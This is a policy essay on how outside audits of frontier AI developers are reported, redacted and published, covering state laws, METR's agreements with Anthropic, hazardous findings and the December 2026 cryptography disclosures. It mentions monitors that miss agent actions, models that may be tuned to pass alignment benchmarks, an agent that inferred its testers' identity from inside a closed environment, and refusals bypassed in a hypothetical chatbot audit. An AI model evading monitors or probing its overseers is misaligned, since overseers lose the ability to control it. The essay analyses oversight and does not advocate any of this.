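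California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, also relies on developers to report on themselves. DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Large frontier developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, disclose the results and describe the role of any third-party evaluators, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). The public therefore learns whether an evaluator took part but has no right to the evaluator's report, and a developer that used no evaluator can comply by saying so. Developers may also redact what they publish.

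California's government knows more than the public about the risks of models that companies use internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, and the Legislature told the office to set up a confidential channel for submitting them. A company's most capable model may be one it has not yet released, so the company may report the most serious risks only to the state.

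New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's approach more closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

The White House accord calls for outside scrutiny, but the board is the only designated reader of the results. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company is to work with an independent "auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The signatories write that these arrangements will give "each company, its customers, and the public confidence" in the technology, but customers and the public would have to base that confidence solely on the fact that an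 audit took place. Desai argues that reports should state their scope, limits and material findings clearly enough for boards, regulators and customers, whereas a company can fulfill the accord without showing regulators or customers anything.

The deadlines weaken the first round further. The companies are due to hire their auditors by the end of December but have until January 31, 2027, to set minimum standards for their internal controls, so an auditor may start work before the company has set the standards to audit against. By the same date, each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor hired in late December is unlikely to have finished by then, so the committee will probably hold its first review without an audit report. The companies did promise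 to announce one document by the end of December, Stan reports, but it is a roadmap for their technical safety controls that they will write themselves.

| Rule | Does it call for an outside audit? | What the government receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Yes, every year | The full audit report, with reasons for any removals | The audit report, possibly with removals, within three months |
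| EU code of practice | No, though it asks for some outside testing | The developer's model report | A summary of the model report where needed for safety |
| California's SB 53 | No | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | The developer's own account, including the role of any outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Incident reports | The developer's safety framework |
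| White House accord | Yes, but voluntary | No audit report | No audit report |

From 2028, Illinois will require an outside audit of frontier developers and a published version of the report. None of the rules in the table combines the two.

The federal government can also learn about frontier models through its own reviews. Newsday (2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 lets developers volunteer their most advanced systems for national security vetting for up to a month before release. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish the framework for these reviews, which the administration was still keeping confidential. At that time, the public knew neither the results of the reviews nor the rules the government was using. Secrecy is easier to defend for the results than for the framework, which could be published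 without revealing any company's secrets.

### What happens to a copy that the government holds

A regulator with a full report can check whether the public version is fair. But an intruder may steal the report from the regulator, or an official may pass it to a journalist. Sharing between agencies adds to the risk because each new recipient gives more people and computers access to the report. In California, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law requires agencies to consider the risks to trade secrets and public safety, among other things.

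A company's report can lawfully become public through public-records law. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act and similar state laws, anyone can ask an agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. A company's report generally becomes an agency record once the agency holds it. The federal act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but the agency has to decide which passages qualify, and a requester who disagrees can sue. A company that hands over a candid report therefore cannot be sure how much of it will stay confidential. Lawmakers can reduce this uncertainty by specifically exempting this type of report.

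SB 53 has such an exemption. It excludes incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use and certain reports by employees from California's Public Records Act. It does not cover audit reports, presumably because SB 53 does not require any. A developer that volunteered one to the state would have to rely on the Public Records Act's more general exemptions. SB 53's exemption also does not bind federal agencies. If the state passed an incident report to a federal agency, that agency would need a reason under federal law to refuse a request for its copy.

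An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required an outside auditor to write a report and exempted that report from public-records requests. The developer would have kept the unredacted copy for as long as the model was available, plus five years, and the attorney general could have seen it on request. With this arrangement, a state does not need to store the most sensitive version. But the attorney general must know when to ask, and until then the audited company may have the only complete copy. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill a year before lawmakers passed SB 53 (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, 2025).

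In the European Union, citizens and residents can request documents that the Commission holds. The Commission may refuse to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Digital Services Act and the AI Act also impose confidentiality duties on officials. Under the White House accord, audit reports do not go to the government, so journalists cannot request them from it and officials cannot read them.

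Exemptions stop journalists from checking whether the regulator acted on what it knew. California offers a partial remedy. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish annual anonymized summaries of incident reports, according to Kilpatrick Townsend. But there are so few large developers that a summary detailed enough to be useful may reveal which company it concerns, so the office may write vague ones.

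### Does the public need the evidence or only a conclusion?

All these tiers work only if a reader can rely on a conclusion without seeing everything behind it. Brundage and colleagues defend this assumption because much of the evidence is secret and takes expertise to read, and because the same arrangement works in other industries. They also want to prevent developers from learning the exact test and training their models to pass it. To make the conclusions trustworthy, they propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and answer to a new oversight body, which could revoke the accreditation of those who do poor work. The body would be modeled on the one that supervises the auditors of US listed companies.

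Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is premature for the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Cotra works at METR, and some METR staff contributed to the paper by Brundage and colleagues, so the disagreement is among people who favor outside scrutiny. An auditor can verify a claim only if it is precise, and Cotra finds companies' claims about this risk too vague to confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra concludes that outside investigators should for now focus on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators are not lying, but they could judge for themselves what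 the evidence means.

Cotra expects three benefits. Developers could copy what works at other companies, which they rarely learn in private because sharing details with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Outside scientists, who gain less than company staff from moving fast, could help set standards. And outsiders could tell good evaluators from lenient ones, which is very hard when an evaluator publishes only an overall judgment.

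Brundage and colleagues' argument is weakest where it relies on the comparison with other industries. Accountants have detailed shared rules about what counts as revenue, so a reader can guess what another competent accountant would have concluded. Nobody can make that guess about an audit of whether a model would deceive its developer. The European platform audits show how much can depend on the auditor even under a detailed law. The negative conclusions on systemic risk in X's audits disappeared after X changed auditors. A body that oversees auditors could catch conflicts of interest and careless work, but it could not determine which of two careful auditors was right about a question researchers have not settled. Publishing only the conclusion can also hide the more useful half of a review. A reader told only that METR agreed with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report would have missed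 METR's criticism of the evidence.

The need for expertise to interpret the evidence is also a poor reason to withhold it. Many people with that expertise work at universities or for other auditors and can explain the evidence to everyone else, so confidentiality alone has to justify withholding it.

One difficulty with Cotra's proposal is that some evidence is dangerous to publish. Cotra's argument is about loss of control rather than chemical weapons, but evidence about loss of control can also be dangerous. For example, a detailed list of what a monitor misses would help people get around it. Another difficulty is that the first benefit depends on the practical detail that companies are most likely to call a trade secret. Publishing that detail would hurt the developer and help its competitors.

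Most audits of frontier developers are voluntary, so a company that dislikes publication can hire an auditor who publishes less. A norm of openness among evaluators might therefore send business to the lenient evaluators Cotra wants to expose. Cotra expects the norm to make lenient evaluators harder to use instead, but that seems plausible only if customers, investors or lawmakers refuse to accept an audit without published evidence.

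Even METR did not share the prompts or code behind its report on the incident in which OpenAI's AI breached Hugging Face, though the report has an appendix on methods. Cotra acknowledges that limited capacity and the protection of intellectual property rule out perfect transparency, but still tells careful readers of the report that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". Outsiders cannot fully test this claim, because it depends partly on material they have not seen. But they know what METR held back, and they can see far more of the reasoning than a one-word opinion would show.

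Auditors should therefore publish more evidence when a question is less settled. An auditor can establish by counting whether the monitor in the invented finding checked every action, so "212 of 4,000 sessions" and a sentence on how the auditor chose the sessions give the public most of what it needs. Whether the same monitor would catch a model trying to deceive it is a contested judgment, so the auditor should publish the test design, the results and examples of the model's behavior, with a specific reason for anything left out. Most people would still read only the conclusion, but researchers the company does not pay could read the rest and object.

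## Who decides whether and when an audit is published?

No law yet requires frontier developers in the United States to publish an outside audit, so the publication rights in the auditor's contract with the company determine who may publish, delay, edit, redact or veto the report. Online platforms in the European Union have much less room to bargain, because the Digital Services Act requires them to publish their audits. An evaluator who tests only a public product can usually publish without asking the developer, but one who wants internal documents has to agree to terms first.

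### What the contract can say

Publication rights consist of several terms, and a company can give up one while keeping another that has much the same effect. The hypothetical audit of an AI agent's monitor, which found 212 failed sessions out of 4,000 and that a manager knew of the fault before the release, can illustrate these terms.

A company with a veto over publication can stop the report, and the public may never learn that an audit took place. The veto can affect the text even if the company never uses it, because an auditor who knows that the client can block publication of months of work has a reason to soften criticism of a manager in advance.

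A right to redact lets the company remove particular content, and how much it can remove depends on the grounds in the contract. If the company may redact only hazardous detail and trade secrets, the manager's delay stays in the report. If it may redact anything not already public, it can remove the delay, the failure rate and the test, leaving an opinion with nothing to support it.

A right to correct facts is narrower and also helps readers. If the company shows that the auditor counted 12 of the failed sessions twice, for example, the auditor should change the figure to 200 of 3,988. But the contract should leave judgments to the auditor, such as whether to call the fault "serious" or "moderate".

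During a notice period, the company has the audit report before the public does. It can use the time to finish an update for its customers or prepare a press release. A notice period with a fixed end only delays publication. But if the auditor has to wait until the company confirms that its repairs are complete, the company can hold the report back indefinitely, even if it has no formal right to veto publication.

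A right to withdraw lets the company leave an audit partway through and take its information with it. If the audit covers only that company, this right amounts to a veto over publication.

The contract may also let the auditor say publicly that the company used any of these rights. Without this term, readers may be unable to tell a heavily redacted report from a complete one. The term also discourages companies from using these rights, since a company will be more reluctant to withdraw if its customers will hear of it.

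### How METR's terms have changed

METR had to submit evaluation reports to companies for review and approval under some of its earlier arrangements, but not in the pilot behind its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. For the pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they monitored their AI agents. METR then wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft, explicitly as notice rather than as a request for approval. During that week, it made minor edits to correct details or add information the companies offered.

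Under an arrangement that Anthropic announced in October 2026, six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories defined in advance, and it decides whether something falls into one of them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, confidential communications with lawyers and information about model architecture as examples. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

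Anthropic had more freedom to redact the two reports about it that METR published on November 5, 2026. It could redact "any non-public information" from both *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Work on the assessment began on August 12, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That was two months before Anthropic announced the narrower categories, which may explain the difference.

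| Term | Pilot with four companies, May 2026 | Embedded access at Anthropic, October 2026 | Assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the company block publication? | No | No | METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions |
| What could the company redact? | Any non-public information about itself | Material in narrow, predefined categories | Any non-public information |
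| What did METR say, or may it say, about redactions? | It noted those it judged highly relevant to its conclusions | It may describe them and say whether they were justified | It could say whether Anthropic made any and whether findings depended on them |

In each column the company makes the final decision on redactions, so the absence of a veto gives auditors less freedom to publish than it seems to. Anthropic let METR share its overall conclusions in November but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A veto would have been worse for readers, who now at least know that the evidence exists and that METR thought it was important.

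The October terms should be better for readers if Anthropic interprets the categories narrowly. Customer data is a fairly clear category, but communications with lawyers is easier to interpret broadly, because a company can involve its lawyers in investigating an incident from the first day. METR's freedom to call a redaction unjustified therefore matters, although outsiders would then have to choose between METR's word and Anthropic's without seeing the passage.

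### How late is a report?

Contracts deal with the delay between finishing a report and publishing it, but readers also wait while the auditor works. The pilot assessed the four companies between February 16 and March 16, 2026, and the report appeared in May. The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have taken longer. On May 8, METR published its review of a section of the February 2026 report. It published its reviews of two sections of the August report on October 20 and November 5. Until each review appeared, the public had Anthropic's account without METR's comments. The November review covered the models Anthropic had on July 15, nearly four months earlier.

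Much of this time presumably went into the audit itself, and a rushed audit would not be better. But conclusions about AI models go out of date quickly, so if a company can delay a report by even a month, a warning in it may be out of date by the time it is published. METR designed the pilot to be repeated periodically, independent of particular model releases. If reports are due on a regular schedule, such as every spring and autumn, readers will notice when one is missing. If audits happen only at the company's invitation, nobody outside knows when to expect a report.

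### Silent withdrawal

A company in METR's pilot could leave at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce that it had left. METR prepared its private reports before that approval, so a company could read what METR thought of it before deciding whether to stay.

If companies can leave an audit program after reading their reports but before publication, the published reports can mislead readers even when each one is accurate. Suppose 20 companies agree to audits, each with its own report, and the auditor finds a serious fault at 8 of them. After reading their reports, 6 of those 8 companies leave. Two of the other 12 also leave, for unrelated reasons such as a merger that takes up their staff's time. The auditor publishes the remaining 12 reports, 2 of which describe a serious fault. A reader would conclude that about 17% of the audited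 companies had a serious fault, when the true figure is 40%.

If the auditor announced that 8 companies had left, readers would know that the share of all the companies with a serious fault lay between 10%, if none of the 8 had one, and 50%, if they all did. This range is wide, but it includes the true figure. Naming the 8 would tell customers more, since three quarters of the companies that left had a serious fault, compared with one in six of those that stayed. But it would also cast suspicion on the two that left for innocent reasons, which is a reasonable argument for letting companies leave quietly. Publishing only the number of departures would avoid most of that harm.

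The bias comes from companies leaving after they know the result. If a quarter of the companies instead left before the auditor had tested anything, on average 2 of the 8 with a serious fault and 3 of the 12 others would go. Of the remaining 15, 6 would have a serious fault, which is still 40%. An auditor could therefore let companies leave without an announcement until testing starts, and announce any exit after that.

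Unlike the example, the Frontier Risk Report was a single report about the industry. If a company had left, the report would have lost that company's evidence, and with so few companies taking part, this could have considerably changed its overall picture of the industry. The four companies named in the report stayed to the end, but their names don't show whether a fifth joined and left.

Without the option of a silent exit, some companies might have refused to join, and the public would have learned even less. Companies with something to hide might also have stayed away from the start, which would bias the results too. But refusals should distort the results less than exits by companies that have read their reports, because a company deciding whether to join can only guess what the auditor will find, unless its managers already have a very good idea of its faults.

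### What METR left out to stay on good terms

METR says that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this was one reason it offered the silent exit in the pilot. It also led METR to set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, so METR accepted some that it might otherwise have disputed. The companies redacted several interesting details that supported METR's main claims. METR did not mention these redactions individually because it judged that they did not matter enough to its conclusions.

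METR left some things out before any company had seen a draft. It sometimes chose not to make an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. Any careful editor would cut such a claim, but it would be a problem if METR kept flattering claims that were equally weak, and readers cannot check whether it did. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. This probably made it easier for four competitors to take part in one report, but it also removed what a customer choosing between them would most want to know.

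A redaction statement will not reveal this kind of omission, because it covers only text that the auditor wrote and that was later removed. Stronger publication rights would help only indirectly, by making the auditor less afraid of losing its relationship with the company. METR stands by its conclusions and says the companies gave it more editorial independence than it had in previous engagements. It also says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public get to see.

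### Can such an evaluator be a real check?

Gyges (2026) goes further than METR's own admissions, asking in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* whether it is one and concluding that it is not. Gyges was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to embed evaluators such as METR in frontier developers. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The article appeared on September 16, a month before Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access.

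Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to judge it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models, and Gyges points out that these are worth money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a program at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, to the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges concedes having no proof that the grantmaker intended the money for METR. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about the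 risks of AI.

Gyges has two further objections. The first is that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The second is that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, so METR's staff know that they had better "play nice". Gyges ranks this last objection as the least serious, but for publication it seems the most serious, because even an evaluator with no friends at the company and no free tokens would have to consider how a harsh report might affect its future access.

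Neither METR nor Anthropic appears to have replied to Gyges directly, but both have published statements that answer parts of the criticism. METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it acknowledges using a significant amount of free tokens. It also says that it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction, and it promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in the relevant report. These rules deal with direct payments, whereas Gyges's complaint about Coefficient Giving concerns investors and an intermediary. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it is unlikely to need any AI company's money, but it still needs the companies' permission to get access.

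METR has also claimed less for itself than Gyges's criticism suggests. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which concerns its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, METR said that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. The comparison with bank supervisors is Anthropic's, and Gyges's objections weaken it more than any other part of the proposal.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need independence and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works with Anthropic's equipment in Anthropic's offices depends on it operationally in the ordinary sense, at least for this project. Anthropic addresses this concern better in the publication terms, where it gave up the veto and allowed METR to criticize its redactions. It is also working with two other evaluators,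 SecureBio and Accenture. Having more evaluators makes it harder to hide a problem that any of them might find, but it also makes it easier for Anthropic to part with one and still say that outsiders are checking its work.

The November assessment gives some evidence against Gyges. METR said at the top of the page that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence, which a captive evaluator would have been tempted to put in a footnote or leave out. The same sentence also supports Gyges, since METR had no power to publish that evidence. Gyges is right that METR cannot make Anthropic do anything. But an evaluator can still inform lawmakers, customers and investors who have some power, provided that it can publish and expects to be given access again afterward.

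Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. To answer the objection about companies' power over evaluators, a government would have to guarantee access by law, so that a company could not replace an evaluator after an unwelcome report. Public money alone would not be enough, because the objection applies even to METR, which already operates without the companies' money.

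## Which findings are too dangerous to publish, and for how long?

Even when a client can't veto publication, an auditor should withhold some hazardous details. Some kinds of detail are dangerous for a few weeks and others permanently, so a single rule would withhold too much or too little.

### Four kinds of hazardous detail

A weakness that the company can fix is dangerous to publish until the fix reaches everyone who needs it. The company may be able to fix its own servers in a day, but fixing software that customers run themselves takes longer because each customer has to install the update.

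Dangerous knowledge, such as a chatbot's explanation of how to make a toxin, stays dangerous after the developer fixes the chatbot, and an auditor who publishes it cannot take it back. Secrecy may eventually become pointless, but only if the same information appears elsewhere.

Test questions lose their value once models train on them. Developers collect much of their training text from the internet, so a published test can end up in it, and a later model may then score well because it trained on the answers. This harms future audits until the auditor retires the questions. Questions that also contain dangerous knowledge remain harmful to publish after that.

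Descriptions of defenses, such as what a monitor checks or how many people watch the alerts at night, help an attacker plan even when the defenses work as intended. They stay useful until the company changes the defenses, which may take years. An auditor can still publish how often a defense failed in testing without explaining how it works.

### Four questions for each part of a finding

A finding often contains several of these kinds of information, so the auditor should assess each part separately, asking who could use it, what it reveals that isn't already public, whether a fix exists, and whether a less detailed statement would still support the conclusion.

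Someone other than the company should judge how much a detail adds to public knowledge, because the company has reasons both to understate and to exaggerate it. When disputing how serious a finding is, the company may say that a chatbot's answers contain nothing new, but when asking for cuts to the report, it may say that they are too dangerous to mention.

In the invented example, a chatbot gave 30 answers about nerve agents that two chemists judged useful to a poisoner. The auditor reports them to the developer on March 3. A third chemist, whom the developer does not pay, compares the 30 answers with standard textbooks and finds that 12 go beyond them. The auditor also finds that the same questions draw dangerous answers from a competitor's open-weight model. Anyone can download that model's weights, so the competitor cannot fix the copies people already have.

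| Part of the finding | Who could use it? | What does it add? | Is there a fix? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The questions | Anyone with an account | A way past the refusal that is not yet public | Only for the audited chatbot | Withhold, and review in a year |
| The answers | Someone with chemical training | In 12 cases, more than textbooks contain | No | Withhold indefinitely |
| The scoring guide | Developers preparing for the next test | What the auditor counts as dangerous | Write a new guide | Withhold until the auditor replaces it |
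| The description of the filter | Anyone trying to get around it | How the filter decides what to block | Replace the filter | Withhold while the filter is in use |
| The numbers and dates | Customers, regulators and the public | Whether the developer kept its promise | None needed | Publish after the repair |

The developer repairs its safeguards on April 20, and the auditor repeats the test a week later. The published wording might be:

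The developer claimed that its chatbot would not help anyone make a nerve agent. This claim was false, and the finding is serious. In 43 of 50 attempts, the chatbot answered questions it should have refused. Two chemists judged 30 of the answers accurate enough to be useful to a poisoner, and a third chemist found that 12 of those 30 went beyond standard textbooks. The developer learned of the problem on March 3 and changed the chatbot's safeguards on April 20. When retested on April 27, the chatbot answered in 2 of 50 attempts. The auditor has withheld the questions because they may work on other models, and will review that decision next May. The auditor has also withheld the answers, the scoring guide and a description of the safeguards.

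A hospital group can use this statement to decide whether to buy the system. The group still has to trust three chemists, but it knows what they judged and how the result changed after the repair. The auditor does not name the competitor's model, because a poisoner would then know which model to try.

### Coordinated disclosure and its limits

Software security has long used coordinated disclosure for flaws that can be fixed. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, gives it a fixed time to prepare a repair, and then publishes the details whether or not the repair is ready. The delay protects users while the maker works, and the deadline gives a maker that would rather do nothing a reason to act.

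This works for AI when the flaw is in a product that someone can update. It would work for the invented AI agent whose monitor let some actions through unchecked, provided the deadline leaves customers time to update their own servers. In 2026, an independent security researcher found a bug in METR's website for viewing test transcripts and reported it privately. METR took the faulty part offline and paid the researcher a reward.

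Waiting for a repair before publishing works badly when no complete repair exists, because the wait could last forever. A developer can train a model to refuse more often, but the same weakness may reappear when someone words the request differently, and the developer can't control other people's copies of an open-weight model.

A publication deadline is also a weaker threat here than in software security. A software researcher can credibly promise to publish everything after the agreed period, but no responsible auditor would publish instructions for a nerve agent because a developer was slow. The auditor can only threaten to publish the conclusion, such as "the developer has known since March that its chatbot helps poisoners and has not fixed it". That would still embarrass most companies enough to make them act, so the contract should guarantee the auditor's right to publish at least the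 conclusion by a fixed date.

When many models share a weakness, the auditor has to warn every affected developer, and each warning is another chance for a leak. Publishing details when the first developer is ready exposes the rest, but waiting for the slowest keeps useful information from the other developers' customers. The best compromise is probably to publish the conclusion about each product once its developer has repaired it, and withhold the method until all the products are repaired.

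### How governments publish dangerous capabilities

Government testers have mostly avoided the problem by publishing in general terms. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. It aims to publish a selection of results while restricting proprietary, sensitive and national security information. Its first results, published in 2024, identified five models only by colors such as red and purple, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024).

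For about two years, AISI shared its results mainly with other parts of government and with AI companies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* then gave the public its first overview, combining results from tests of more than 30 models. According to the law firm CMS's summary, the report found that models now outperform PhD-level baselines on biology questions about general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. Someone planning a poisoning could not use this finding. But readers also can't tell from it how much a model would help someone carry out the work in a laboratory, which matters more for judging the danger.

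The published results on hacking are more informative. AISI measures the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports how quickly that length has been growing. In November 2025, AISI estimated that it was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its internal estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. These figures can help a bank decide how quickly to improve its defenses without teaching hackers any techniques.

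An audit report must be more specific than a report on trends, because its readers want to know about one company. If a report combines results from 30 models, a customer can't tell which of them failed. AISI's hacking results show only that a well-chosen measurement can support a conclusion even if the report leaves out the method behind it.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI had to disclose weaknesses that no single company can repair. They announced in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. An outside auditor testing the same models might have found them too.

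The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. Newer "post-quantum" methods, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share them and can replace the current ones. But banks, websites and governments all have to switch, and the two companies expect to finish moving their own systems only in the first half of 2027. Anyone who recorded encrypted messages before the switch may be able to read them later, so the method of attack will remain dangerous for some time afterward.

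The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on two other targets, a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and a shortened version of the common cipher AES. The different treatment makes sense because neither of those attacks affected a system in use.

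Withholding the methods can prevent outsiders from checking a finding. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme. Subtler results may need a computer-checked proof, and experts then have to confirm that it proves the right statement. Outsiders could neither run code nor examine a proof for the December findings.

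On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies publicly warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but did not name the cryptography. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published separate research on the mathematics behind the post-quantum methods, and people mixed the two stories together. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to tell how severe the threat was, and that the price of Bitcoin plunged.

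In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) blames the vagueness. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who could have explained the findings were sworn to secrecy, so everyone else relied on hints. Soghoian fears that encryption will be replaced in a rush, which would cost more than a planned replacement and might take down important systems.

The secrecy was also incomplete. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that, along with its warning, the NSA published guidance telling operators of classified and military networks which encryption methods to remove, including some that websites widely use. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from that list which type of encryption the hidden discovery probably concerned. The government had given specialists a good clue without explaining anything to the public. If operators must know what to replace, the affected systems will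 become public anyway, and an official statement naming them would have prevented some of the confusion. Officials might answer that confirming a guess tells adversaries where to direct their computing power, since knowing that a mathematical solution exists helps in finding it. The list weakens that argument because it had already helped specialists make the guess.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) distinguishes caution in disclosing discoveries from slowing down research. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, considers responsible disclosure essential when people need time to assess a discovery and protect deployed systems. But she also argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies.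 She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the field's growth, though the history she cites doesn't depend on that interest.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. The NSA has disputed such reports, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. If Goldwasser is right that others will make the same discoveries, then secrecy can only delay them, and the delay is useful only if people use it to replace the weak encryption. A pause would also keep defenders from learning what else is weak.

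### The auditor's files as a target

Thieves who want withheld findings can also target the auditor, which may hold secrets from several developers and have far fewer security staff than any of those developers. METR (2026) disclosed in August that outsiders had gotten into its systems, or tried to, on two notable occasions earlier in the year.

In March, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR did not notice sooner partly because its tests normally use many credits, and because the developer had donated them, so no bill arrived. In May, attackers made heavy use of AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, possibly to gain access to frontier models. During the same period, a bug in METR's transcript website made some unpublished data accessible. METR believes that the attackers never found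 the bug and that nobody took sensitive information in either incident.

METR sorts its data into four classes, from published results up to highly sensitive information such as how a company trains its models. The database behind the website was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but someone had accidentally included outputs from models in a more sensitive class. Classifying data this way protects it only if each file is put in the right class. METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems and hired a security lead. It already restricted researchers to transcripts from models they were authorized to see, as METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes.

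Systems under test can also learn about the auditor. In April 2026, AISI reported an experiment that ran an AI agent in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Sensitive files are safest from theft if the auditor never takes them away. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. For material too sensitive to share directly, an AI system could produce a summary or an analysis. But these arrangements leave the evidence with the company, so the auditor may have only notes to defend a finding that the company later disputes. That risk is probably worth accepting for the most dangerous material, such as the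 30 answers about nerve agents. It isn't worth accepting for records of who knew about a fault and when, because a thief would have little use for them and they are the records the company has the most reason to get rid of.

### Can "hazard" be a cover for embarrassment?

Almost any safeguard failure sounds dangerous to describe, so a company that wants to hide one can nearly always cite public safety. In the chatbot example, the developer might ask the auditor to cut "43 of 50" because a high success rate would encourage attackers. That would be a reasonable concern before the repair, but afterward readers would mostly learn from the old rate how bad the safeguards were.

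Once a failure is fixed, it is seldom dangerous to publish what the company promised, when it learned of the failure and how long it took to act. These are also the facts most likely to embarrass the company. In the December cryptography statement, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their "exact discovery timelines" as well as their methods. A timeline might help a rival government estimate how hard the discovery was, but it would also show how long the companies and the government knew before they warned anyone else. VandeHei dates their private conversations to the summer, months before the public warning. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but the public cannot check this without the dates.

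METR's account of its own incidents shows that an organization can delay publication without hiding embarrassing facts. METR waited until it had dealt with the problems, then published an account that included the three weeks of theft. But it showed the text to several AI companies first and made minor wording changes in response.

The objection has limits, because details that are harmless individually can be revealing together, as the NSA's list was. An auditor also has a personal reason to be too cautious, because people will blame the auditor if a published detail helps someone commit a murder, but few will notice if a detail is withheld needlessly. The auditor should therefore record, for each detail withheld, who could misuse it and when the danger will probably end, then publish it on that date unless someone gives a new reason to wait.

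## How can a reader trust a redacted report?

A reader can't tell from a gap in an audit report alone whether it hides a recipe for a toxin or a fact that would have changed the reader's mind. To reassure that reader, companies and auditors can mark each removal, give a reason for it, let an outsider read both versions, publish the outsider's opinion, and keep the full text for later inspection. METR's reviews of Anthropic, which now span just over a year, are the best record of how most of these safeguards work in practice.

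### What each safeguard catches

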